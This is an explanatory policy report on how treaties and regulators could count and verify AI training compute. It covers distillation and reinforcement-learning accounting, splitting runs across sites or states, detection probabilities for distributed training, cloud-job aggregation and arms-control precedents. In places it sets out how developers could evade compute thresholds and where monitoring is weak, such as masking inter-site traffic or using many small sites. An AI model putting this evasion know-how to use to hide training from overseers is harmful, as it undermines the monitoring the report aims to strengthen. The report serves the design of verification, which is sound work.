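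**Teacher models.** In distillation, a smaller model (the student) is trained on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Neither set of rules adds the teacher's training to the student's total. If they did, every small model trained on the outputs of a leading one would cross the threshold, including many built by universities and start-ups. Erben and colleagues also see no reliable way to convert a teacher's contribution into FLOP. They would, however, count the computation a teacher uses to produce outputs tailored to the student, and the Commission counts it if the data stay private.

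Excluding the teacher model's training from the count does little harm to the search for undeclared runs, because that training was either declared or was itself a violation.

**Reinforcement learning.** Training a model by trial and error may use most of the computation to produce attempts and very little to adjust the model's parameters. The extreme case in the study by Erben and colleagues is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues count both, because the games depended on the program's skill at the time and would have been of little use for training another program. The European rule on unpublished data leads to the same result.

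This complicates verification, because producing attempts is the same kind of work as running a finished model for customers. If four of the five sites generated attempts and the fifth updated the model, the legal total would still be 1.5×10^25 FLOP, but a monitor that detects only parameter updates would count at most 3×10^24. To count the rest, the verifier would have to know how the other four sites' outputs were used. It is also unclear how to count the computation behind answers that a company first gives to paying customers and later uses to train the next version of the model.

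### Two firms or states, one model

Joint training raises the question of who has to report the total. If a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the responsible developer, but it decides case by case and may hold the consortium itself responsible. If one company commissions a model from another and markets it, the commissioning company is responsible. These rules are more useful for marketed products than for a model that several partners keep for their own use.

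A treaty that gave each state its own allowance would have a worse problem, because two states could each contribute 7.5×10^24 FLOP to the five-site run and truthfully say they had stayed below 10^25. The simplest remedy is to count the model's full total against every party that knowingly takes part, so that sharing the work never reduces anyone's total. Counting only parties above a minimum share would exempt a university that lends a partner a few chips, but the treaty would have to measure each partner's share over the life of the model.

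Runs shared with partners outside the treaty are harder to count, because the verifier can inspect a member state's contribution but not the rest of the run, and so cannot work out the total alone. A treaty could require members to declare any work, whatever its size, on a model they share with a non-member. This would burden ordinary research collaborations, which is a reason to limit the duty to sites already on the register.

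### When splitting is itself an offence

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000. Customers could avoid the report by making several smaller deposits, so the bank must count cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Splitting transactions to avoid the report, which lawyers call structuring, is also a federal crime. The crime covers deposits spread over several days or banks, and it applies even if the money is legal. Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for dividing or altering AI work to avoid regulation.

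An AI rule should follow the banking rules in separating how computation is added up from whether the developer meant to avoid the threshold. A bank adds up deposits using facts it knows, regardless of the customer's purpose, which matters only for the criminal charge of structuring. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required proof that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to show that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to avoid it.

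For an equivalent AI offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that the pieces of work contributed to one model, that together they passed the threshold or would have done, and that the accused split them to avoid reporting the total. Purpose would probably be the hardest to prove, because developers have good reasons to use several sites, such as a shortage of power or chips at any one site, whereas few people have a good reason to make four deposits of $9,000 in a week. Internal messages would be the best evidence. A series of jobs that all stop just below a threshold would be some evidence of intent, but a court would want to hear the developer's explanation.

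If the legal threshold applies to the whole model, a separate offence for splitting a run is largely unnecessary. Splitting a run across five sites does not change its total compute, so a developer who fails to report a run above the threshold has broken the law, whatever the reason for the split. A separate offence would mainly help against people who assist with the split or who are stopped before the total reaches the threshold. It would also help with registration thresholds. Chips in five buildings may not yet be training the same model, so a rule that registers each building separately needs another way to deal with an owner who keeps every building just below the limit.

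American banks also have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including those that look like structuring. Cloud companies could have a similar duty at, say, half the legal threshold, but split training runs would be harder for them to spot. A bank can add up a day's cash from its own books, while a training run may last for months and involve several companies, none of which can tell from its own records that the others are working on the same model.

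A criminal offence is of little use against a state, because no prosecutor can search a government's internal messages. A treaty should therefore count the computation that went into the model, regardless of why it was split.

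## How can a run spread over several sites be detected?

Even if all of a model's computation legally counts as one run, the verifier still has to find the sites and show that they worked on the same model. Until recently this problem seldom arose, because a large run needed all its chips in one place.

### Why large runs used to need one site

Developers usually give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the training examples. After every step, the groups exchange their adjustments, average them and continue from the same parameters. Each exchange is about as large as the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes. A fast link inside a data centre, at 400 gigabits a second, carries that in four seconds. A 100-megabit internet connection takes more than four hours, and a run repeats the exchange many thousands of times.

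DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500. In INTELLECT-1, a run over the internet, the participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* a version that tolerates hardware failures and can mix different types of chip.

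Large companies use these advances to link several of their own data centres, mainly because it is hard to get enough power in one place. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several sites. Start-ups and volunteers use them to pool chips over the internet, and some want a network that nobody controls. A verifier probably knows about the companies' data centres already and has to work out whether several of them are training one model together. In a pooled run, each site may be too small for the verifier to notice.

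Training runs over the internet are still small. The largest that Rahman had found by May 2026, described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), used 4.8×10^23 FLOP to train a model with 72.7 billion parameters. That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the compute of the largest known run. Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gave a similar thousandfold gap for the largest internet runs in 2025.

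Newer runs have not clearly exceeded Covenant-72B's total computation. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributing machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.6×10^22 FLOP. *Orion-100B*, from macrocosmosai, a developer of distributed training networks, announces training at the scale of 100 billion parameters. A model of that size would need more than 800 billion tokens to exceed Covenant-72B's total.

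In a simulation based on published experiments, Rahman found that sites below every proposed registration size could together exceed current legal thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. Nobody has tried anything close to this. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, and the simulation extrapolates them to as many as 250 times more copies and 300 times more parameters. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. That seems fair, and a verifier can't safely wait for someone to test the finding.

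### Finding a site is not adding up the run

Suppose a violator spreads a run of 10^25 FLOP evenly over 40 sites, and the verifier has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^40 = 87%

This is close to the 90% that a strict standard might require. But on average the verifier finds only two sites, which performed 5% of the computation, or 5×10^23 FLOP. Without evidence of the other 38, these two look like a small project well below the European threshold.

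The same difficulty remains even with a much better search. The run in the table is twice the legal threshold, so the verifier has to find 20 of the 40 sites to prove a violation from the computation at those sites alone.

| Chance of finding each site | Chance of finding at least one | Average share of the run found | Chance of finding at least half the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 5% | Practically zero |
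| 20% | 99.99% | 20% | 0.002% |
| 40% | Practically 100% | 40% | 13% |
| 60% | Practically 100% | 60% | 93% |

A detection probability for distributed runs is therefore ambiguous unless the standard specifies whether it means finding one site or establishing the total.

The 87% also depends on independence. If all the sites have similar buildings and equipment, a search that misses one will probably miss the others. In the extreme case, the verifier finds either all 40 or none, and its chance of finding anything is 5%. (It would at least have the whole run when it succeeded.)

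### What ties the other sites to the first

A verifier that finds one site may be able to trace the others from it. Suppose a run uses 40 sites and the verifier has a 5% chance of finding each one. If a site, once found, has a 60% chance of exposing the whole network, then each site has a 3% chance of giving the run away, and the verifier has a 70% chance of uncovering the entire run. If a found site has only a 20% chance of exposing the others, the verifier's chance falls to 33%. Tripling inspectors' ability to trace other sites from one they have found helps as much as tripling their chance of finding each site, and it may well be cheaper. Both results are somewhat optimistic because they treat the sites as independent, whereas an operator who keeps few records at one site probably keeps few at the others.

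The model itself may be the best evidence of a distributed run. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site continues from the same parameters after synchronising. Matching saved versions at two sites would strongly suggest a common run, since separate runs almost never produce the same parameters. Inspectors would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as two owners downloading the same public model.

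Training records can also show the size of the run before anyone finds the other sites. Say a site's chips could have performed at most 3×10^23 FLOP, but its records describe a model with 200 billion parameters that has trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training that model would take about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, so more than 97% of the work must have happened elsewhere. If the records are genuine and the model was not built from someone else's model, the records are enough to establish the violation.

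Shavit's proposed snapshots would routinely provide such evidence on known chips. For a distributed run, the training history that an owner supplies with each snapshot should include the updates from other sites, since inspectors could not reproduce the result without them. But in the *Agora* run, each participant held only one part of the model, and nobody had all of it. A participant in such a network might be unable to supply the full history, so a rule would have to make somebody responsible for keeping it.

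Ordinary business records can also show that sites are connected. Network logs list the addresses with which a site exchanged data, and invoices may show that the same buyer ordered chips for other locations. Leases, payrolls and travel records can reveal similar links. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) suggests that inspections could link one site to the rest in this way, but acknowledges that a violator could make the network connections hard to trace.

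Power meters are less useful for linking sites to the same run. The method by Kimpson and colleagues, which needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, can show that a known site is training a model, but not which model. Five sites with the same signal may therefore be working for five unrelated customers.

A run may continue even after inspectors prove a violation and close the sites they have found. Because the method by Douillard and colleagues tolerates the loss of some chips, closing two of 40 sites might slow a run by only about 5%. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network, which needs more capacity than arms control has usually provided. At the rate Rahman cites for nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, 18 a year, visiting 40 sites would take more than two years.

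### Split work at cloud companies

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud companies hold much of the evidence needed to add up the parts of the run. Besides the identity checks and shared reports described earlier, Seferis and Fist propose requiring these companies to record each job's chips, duration, energy use and network traffic. They expect the companies to be able to collect these records without reading the customer's code or data.

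Seferis and Fist's method first sorts jobs by comparing each job's total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three cut-offs. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only some counts as potential training. The cut-off for total computation has to be well below the legal threshold, since the pieces of a split run are smaller than the whole. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a cut-off of 10^24.

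The method then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It includes jobs that follow one another, because a later job may continue training the same model, and simultaneous jobs if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined computation or speed exceeds the limit, the customer is due for inspection.

With the same ratio, the cut-off under the European threshold would be 10^23 FLOP. Five jobs of 3×10^24 FLOP would each exceed it. If they exchanged enough data, the method would add them together, for a total of 1.5×10^25 FLOP, and flag the customer.

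Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job does not help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. They accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs. They expect the extra inspections to be manageable because few customers can afford frontier training.

That expectation does not hold for a strict ban. With a legal threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same ratio would put the cut-off for a single job at 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s reach that in 29 days, so the method would require examining the work of many universities and small firms. It would also require covering many more cloud companies than the ten or fewer that can host a frontier run.

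Researchers disagree more about whether the data exchanged between sites would reveal a run. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in this traffic leaves a large, regular flow, and that a training job normally has little reason to exchange data with the outside world. They also noted that the experiments they knew of used only four servers with eight chips each, an argument that Covenant-72B has since weakened. Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably mask the regular pattern. Rahman finds that the traffic could fit within the capacity of an average American household connection, and rates monitoring by internet providers as very ineffective.

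These findings are a smaller problem for cloud monitoring than for monitoring the internet as a whole. A cloud company knows which job sent the data and how much computing that job did, so even modest traffic can be informative. An internet provider sees only encrypted traffic to and from a building. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if sites could train almost independently and combine their results at the end. They argue for the method but do not test it, and they note that the public records of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. Nobody can yet estimate how likely the method is to detect a run.

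The method's most immediate weakness is that the companies don't share the necessary records. It also depends on identity checks that show who is behind each account, because it works customer by customer. CNAS (2026) reported in June that American cloud companies have no binding duty to verify their customers or to pass that information to the government. They probably collect some of it anyway, especially from large customers, but CNAS doesn't consider this a substitute for structured reporting.

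A bill in Congress known as RASA would extend export controls to the remote use of chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. If the Commerce Department then issued rules, cloud companies would have to check that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had licences. These checks would help establish who the customers are, but they would not add up a customer's computation across cloud companies.

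*Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, suggests that the Fourth Amendment, the American protection against unreasonable searches, may protect cloud customers' usage figures less than their encrypted content. It also warns that courts may treat a cloud company as a government agent if the company has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data. A scheme that shares chip-hours and traffic volumes therefore seems easier to defend than one that reads code.

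### Treating all owners as one pool

For chips on a register, a verifier can avoid much of the problem by sampling all owners' chips as a single pool, as Shavit suggests. In the earlier example, 771 inspections a year gave a 90% chance of catching a run that used 314 of one owner's 100,000 chips. Suppose ten owners of that size share the same run equally. If the verifier inspects 771 chips at only one of them, its chance of catching the run drops to 21%. If it inspects about 7,700 chips drawn at random from all one million, the chance is 90% again, because each participating chip is as likely to be sampled as before.

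Pooling also helps with accounts of chip use. The reference run, spread over five known sites with 100,000 H100s each, takes up about 2% of each site's chip time in a month. Suppose each site's accounts have a random error with a standard deviation of 1%, and an alarm goes off at two standard deviations. Testing the sites separately flags at least one of them 96% of the time, but it also raises a false alarm in 11% of months with no undeclared run. Testing the combined total detects the run 99% of the time and raises a false alarm in only 2% of months with no undeclared run.

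The combined test does better because random errors partly cancel, while the hidden work at the five sites adds up. If the meters at all five sites share the same fault, the errors add up too. Keeping false alarms at 2% would then require a higher alarm level, and the detection probability would fall to 47%. The verifier should therefore use different instruments at different sites or check the instruments against each other. The IAEA decided not to guard against small diversions from many plants at once, but for AI, once each site has reliable accounts, the extra effort of combining them is mostly arithmetic.

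Neither kind of pooling covers chips in a state outside the agreement, so if part of a run takes place in such a state, the verifier will need the model's training records to establish the run's total size.

### Registering memory as well as speed

Registration makes it easier to act against a small site, because an unregistered group of chips above the limit is a violation whatever the chips are doing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues set that limit at the combined speed of 16 H100s. It also covered separate chips networked to work together, so it already prohibited an unregistered distributed run. But MIRI observes that the owner of a group below the limit could deny any connection to the other groups in the run.

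Speed is also an incomplete measure of what a site can contribute. In most internet runs, every participant holds the whole model, so the participant with the least memory limits the model's size, as macrocosmosai explains. Some chips have much more memory than others of the same speed. MIRI therefore changed the definition to include any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory next to an AI chip), which is equal to the memory of 16 H100s. A group that exceeds either limit would have to register.

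Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force a violator to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. It would raise the cost of an illicit model of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half. (MIRI's summary, published a month earlier, says the cost of frontier-scale models would nearly double.)

Spreading a run over more sites does not necessarily make its total size easier to work out. If the 40 sites become 200 and each is only a fifth as likely to be found, the verifier still has an 87% chance of finding at least one and still finds two on average, but those two account for 1% of the run instead of 5%. The memory limit is valuable mainly because it raises the violator's costs and the number of people involved.

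Rahman expects the change to burden few honest owners, since an ordinary eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes. It will burden more of them as memory per chip grows. At 144 gigabytes per chip, the highest figure that Rahman gives for one Nvidia product, nine chips exceed the limit. Without regular revision, the rule will unintentionally cover ordinary servers.

### More sites mean more purchases and more people

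Distributing a run takes extra hardware. The *Agora* run had 63% of the efficiency of a comparable H100 system at a single site, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing capacity for the same work. Rahman estimates that a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as a centralised one. If all the extra money went on chips, the violator would need 30,000 H100s for a month-long run instead of 10,000. A worldwide count could then detect the missing chips with an error of 0.05%, which is still a demanding standard but less extreme than the 0.015% it would otherwise need.

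Buying the hardware may attract attention. Rahman estimates that it would cost from under $2 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP to $3.8 billion for one of 10^26. A private company would struggle to spend billions on chips without its bank, suppliers or auditors noticing. A $2 million purchase is ordinary, so financial investigators would need some other reason to look.

People also have to install and maintain the equipment at every site. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a site, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one person does so is 70% for 40 sites with three people each (120 in total), compared with 26% for a single site with 30 people.

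However, a technician who knows about only one site can expose just a fortieth of the run. The people who order the chips or manage the network can expose all of it, but there are fewer of them and they may be more loyal. A reward programme should therefore pay more for information that connects sites. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report breaches of chip export rules. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training.

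Rahman compares the main countermeasures, using judgement rather than measured detection rates:

| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against private violators | Effectiveness against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for registration | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
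| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The chip register should rank first because it works regardless of how many buildings the chips are in. A large number of registered chips ceasing to report their location would itself be a warning. But many chips already in use cannot report their location, and since distributed runs can mix chip types, these older chips could supplement newer ones until they wear out. Whistleblower programmes would be a good complement while that gap lasts, because they need no new hardware and could start at once.

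Runs by states are harder to detect. A government can hide its purchases in a military budget, and its employees may have no safe way to contact a foreign verifier. Rahman concludes that none of these measures alone would be enough against a determined state, but that together they would make distributed runs detectable again. This is plausible, though the ratings do not give the combined probability of detection.

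MIRI is more confident of detection. It expects a secret distributed run to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep this secret. The argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run. But a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer sites, people and purchases, so measures that depend on noticing a large operation would be weakest against the smallest runs the treaty bans.

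## Who decides what level of detection is good enough?

If detection is weakest against the smallest runs that a treaty bans, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests of sensors and inspections can rule out some answers. If satellites found only 30% of hidden sites of a given size, nobody could honestly promise 90% from satellites alone, but the tests could not settle whether 30% is enough. *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s study from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, discusses a seismograph network for which engineers can calculate the chance of detecting a secret nuclear test. Some people would want 90%, while others would expect 30% to deter a violator. The study concludes that there is no objective answer, because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and on what a violator stands to gain or lose.

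### Three inspections or seven

Governments argued for years over what level of detection was good enough when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Distant seismographs can confuse an underground explosion with an earthquake, so in 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to tell them apart. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the size of the proposed network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of explosions of one kiloton or more (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) would take about 650 stations. The head of the British delegation thought 160 to 170 land-based posts could identify the same share of explosions of five kilotons or more, and the conference recommended a system based on that plan. Inspectors would have to conduct on-the-ground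 investigations of the remaining 10% of events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

The dispute then narrowed to the number of inspections on Soviet territory. According to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the United States suggested 20 a year in 1960 and had dropped to seven by February 1963, while the Soviet Union was talking about two or three. The American reduction had some scientific basis. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained that the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes of a given size had fallen by a factor of two and a half. But he denied that any particular number of inspections was "the key to effectiveness" and thought the way inspectors worked might matter more.

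One of the numbers may have come from a misunderstanding. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of its official history, recounts two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviet side came away believing the United States would accept two to four inspections, but Dean maintained that the figure had been eight to ten.

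Seismology could not settle whether three or seven inspections were enough, because the uncertainty about the number of unexplained events mattered more than the gap between the two offers. Suppose that one of a year's unexplained events is a secret test and that inspectors choose which events to visit at random. If there are 20 events, three inspections have a 15% chance of finding the test and seven have a 35% chance. If there are 100, the chances are 3% and 7%. Inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, so their real chances would be better. Daley regards both offers as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept.

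In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. The three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 nuclear tests underground.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the capability the United States wanted in 1963, even without the network that the experts had recommended, and that with the network they would have done about ten times better. Yet governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive nuclear test ban until 1996. An AI treaty that exempts small or distributed runs because verifiers cannot find them today could likewise keep the exemption long after detection improves.

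### The argument over muffled explosions

Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a violator could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect is real, but Daley explains that its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a violator would leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to a violator and reject a ban if any chance of cheating remained, while supporters could stress how hard the deception would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

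Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of these negotiations. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, finds that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want a treaty and believe that workable checks will not cost too much. Opponents of a treaty exploit the real difficulties of designing those checks. Gallagher's account ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily, a policy that better seismographs could not have changed.

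The argument over muffling continues. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) still listed it among the few methods of evasion that deserved serious discussion, although better monitoring had made evasion harder. In February 2026 an American official accused China of having muffled a test in June 2020. According to Batool's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, the organisation that runs the global monitoring network replied that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The reply could not end the dispute, because a well-muffled test would also go undetected. A verifier of AI training would face the same problem if one state accused another of a well-hidden run.

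### Which violations matter?

American officials developed a verification standard that does not require certainty. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, traces it to the 1970s, when the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Reagan's officials thought this was too lax. Under their standard of "effective verification", the United States also had to detect smaller violations that might call for a political response. Woolf finds that the two standards looked much alike in practice when officials defended a treaty before the Senate.

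For AI, this standard would tie the detection threshold to the smallest run that could change the balance between the parties, and the detection time to how long the other side needs to respond. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as significant. SIPRI describes a proposal to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, under which verification would be adequate if it could reveal secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. One year of production at that rate would have been enough for at least 1,000 weapons. That many weapons might have made little military difference between two states with such large arsenals, but former defence secretary Harold Brown expected that a president who defended the figure would make the front page of the *New York Times*.

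The same amount can also matter more to some parties than to others. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* argues that material for 30 more weapons would not entirely upset the balance if China already had 200 or 300, but material for one or two is alarming in a country that has none. Similarly, two countries that openly train models with 5×10^26 FLOP have little to fear from a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. Under a halt, that run might give one country a capability that nobody else has. A detection threshold adequate for a warning agreement could therefore be far too high for a halt.

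Detecting every violation, however small, would require closer monitoring, which SIPRI points out produces more false alarms. Such a demand would also make little sense near an AI threshold, since the European guidelines accept estimates of training computation with a 30% margin of error. Some American critics of arms control went further and wanted proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating. They liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI calls this a tautology. The same statement would be true of hidden data centres, and no search could refute it.

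Governments have also settled for almost no verification when they saw little reason for either side to cheat. Woolf quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, as saying that the 2002 Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it.

In the United States, the formal decision involves a report on verifiability that the Secretary of State signs and Congress receives, usually alongside an assessment by the intelligence agencies (Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The journal adds that the country can still pursue an agreement that is not effectively verifiable if the agreement is in its interest. The Senate then votes on whether to approve a treaty.

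### How access and suspicion feed each other

More inspections may reduce doubt about compliance, but they can also threaten the state that admits the inspectors. Daley cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this danger to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work take place in the same building.

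President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 shows how serious the conflict can be. It would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air to reduce the fear of surprise attack. According to SIPRI, the United States then had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where they were. The flights would have supplied that information, so the Soviet Union had a good military reason to refuse.

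AI data centres fall between missile silos, which are easy to recognise and count, and biotechnology plants, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Chips, power supplies and cooling equipment are visible, but one site may serve customers, researchers and the military. A rival could use records of chip use to learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

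Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. Politicians and officials who must approve the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage. In Shavit's sampling scheme, for example, raising the detection probability from 50% to 90% more than triples the number of chip inspections. Better AI analysis can restore some of the lost certainty, but it also lets a rival infer more from the same records, including those it stored years earlier.

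The historical evidence for the loop is mixed. SIPRI cites an experiment in which student supervisors watched one worker closely and could barely see another. Both workers produced the same amount, but most supervisors came to trust the less closely watched worker more, apparently because the other might have worked only when watched. This suggests that inspections can reinforce distrust. But in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to extensive on-site inspections of their intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they added long-range ones. Woolf reports that 15 years of inspections under the later treaty helped the two governments cooperate and resolve questions about compliance. Inspections can therefore build confidence once both sides want an agreement, which fits Gallagher's account better than a loop in which distrust always grows.

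### Can a verifier learn less?

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from other information and that the inspected party can check what the verifier collected and kept. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several technical options. With confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, both sides agree on a program that examines private data and reveals only the result. Tamper-detecting meters can report a chip's energy use and communication without reading what it computes. The parties could also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for sensitive checks.

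Each option only partly resolves the conflict. Confidential computing may not withstand a capable state, and meters cannot establish exactly what a chip computed. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but this does not show that a whole monitoring system would be safe against a government. Reports that are harmless individually can also reveal a pattern when a verifier collects many of them. A monthly total of training computation exposes little about a laboratory's schedule but may come too late to stop a run. Daily totals would give earlier warning but would also show when the laboratory starts and stops its experiments.

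These methods are most promising at known data centres, where the parties can install equipment in advance. They help much less with finding hidden chips. If a verifier suspects a military building, a neutral data centre elsewhere is no help, and somebody has to let inspectors in. The loop is therefore likely to be hardest to break for challenge inspections.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about secrecy. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker argues that AI verification could become about as acceptable as these arrangements, but only if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips. Experts disagree on whether they can. In estimates collected by the UN Scientific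 Advisory Board, the most optimistic view is that hardware could be ready to produce at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

### Is one missed run too many?

The case for a strict standard is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear tests. A single undetected small test was unlikely to change the military balance, and Rusk made this a condition for accepting a ban. But an undetected training run might produce a model that causes irreversible harm or gives its owner a lasting advantage. Supporters of strict verification can also point to past cheating. *The Verification Issue*, written during the Cold War by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that arms agreements had failed to deter Soviet violations, many of them militarily significant. An agreement that doesn't deter cheating can leave the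 honest party worse off, because that party gives up an activity its rival continues in secret.

This is a good reason to aim for a high detection probability, but not to reject every agreement that falls short of it. An imperfect agreement has to be compared with having no agreement. Rusk told the senators that an unlimited arms race carried graver risks than undetected tests. If two countries refuse a halt because a verifier would catch only 70% of hidden runs, both can train the same models openly. An imperfect agreement is the better choice when most of the danger comes from open competition, but refusal is better when the main danger is that one side will cheat and gain a decisive lead.

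Other critics think monitoring itself could do too much damage. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, warn that unrestrained monitoring could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They would limit it to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any use of monitoring equipment to enforce the rules. The limit on scale protects small firms and universities, but it conflicts with a halt that bans runs on 1,000 chips or fewer. Companies' objections can also be stronger than their governments admit. When a senator doubted that Americans would want communists in their defence plants, former CIA director William Colby agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed might not welcome Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

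Technical objections can also hide a disagreement about the treaty itself. The Federation of American Scientists argues that in the Senate's 1999 debate on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, worries about verification stood in for larger disputes about national security, as they long had. One way to tell the difference is to ask critics in advance what test result would satisfy them. Critics who would reject any result object to the treaty itself, while those who name a detection probability have a technical objection that engineers can work on.

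### How to set and revise the numbers

Daley recommends that the parties agree on threat models before anyone tests a monitoring system. A threat model specifies what the violator can do, such as how many chips it has and whether it can tamper with sensors. Testers would disclose their funding and publish uncertainty ranges, and independent groups would replicate the tests. A panel trusted by both sides would handle sensitive tests, releasing the conclusions and uncertainty ranges but keeping the methods confidential so that they don't help violators evade detection.

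Such tests have to be large enough to narrow the dispute. If a system detects 45 of 50 trial runs, its measured detection probability is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, wide enough for supporters and opponents to each cite a figure that suits them. With 450 detections in 500 trials, the interval shrinks to about 87% to 92%. The politicians would still have to decide whether that is enough, but they would be working from the same figure. They would also need the false-alarm rate from the same trials and an estimate of how much secret information the system leaks.

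The best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that governments later built into the verification system of the 1996 test ban treaty. Its work shows that rivals can test methods together before they agree on a treaty. But twenty years is far too long for AI, because the computation needed for a given capability may fall tenfold in a year. Daley therefore proposes short cycles of testing that could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises, with laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies taking part.

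Baker would also start with a limited system whose powers governments can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all replaced weaker ones and have had no known major failures. But the weaker systems missed serious violations, including secret nuclear facilities, so starting with a limited system suits a warning agreement better than a ban where the first failure could be catastrophic.

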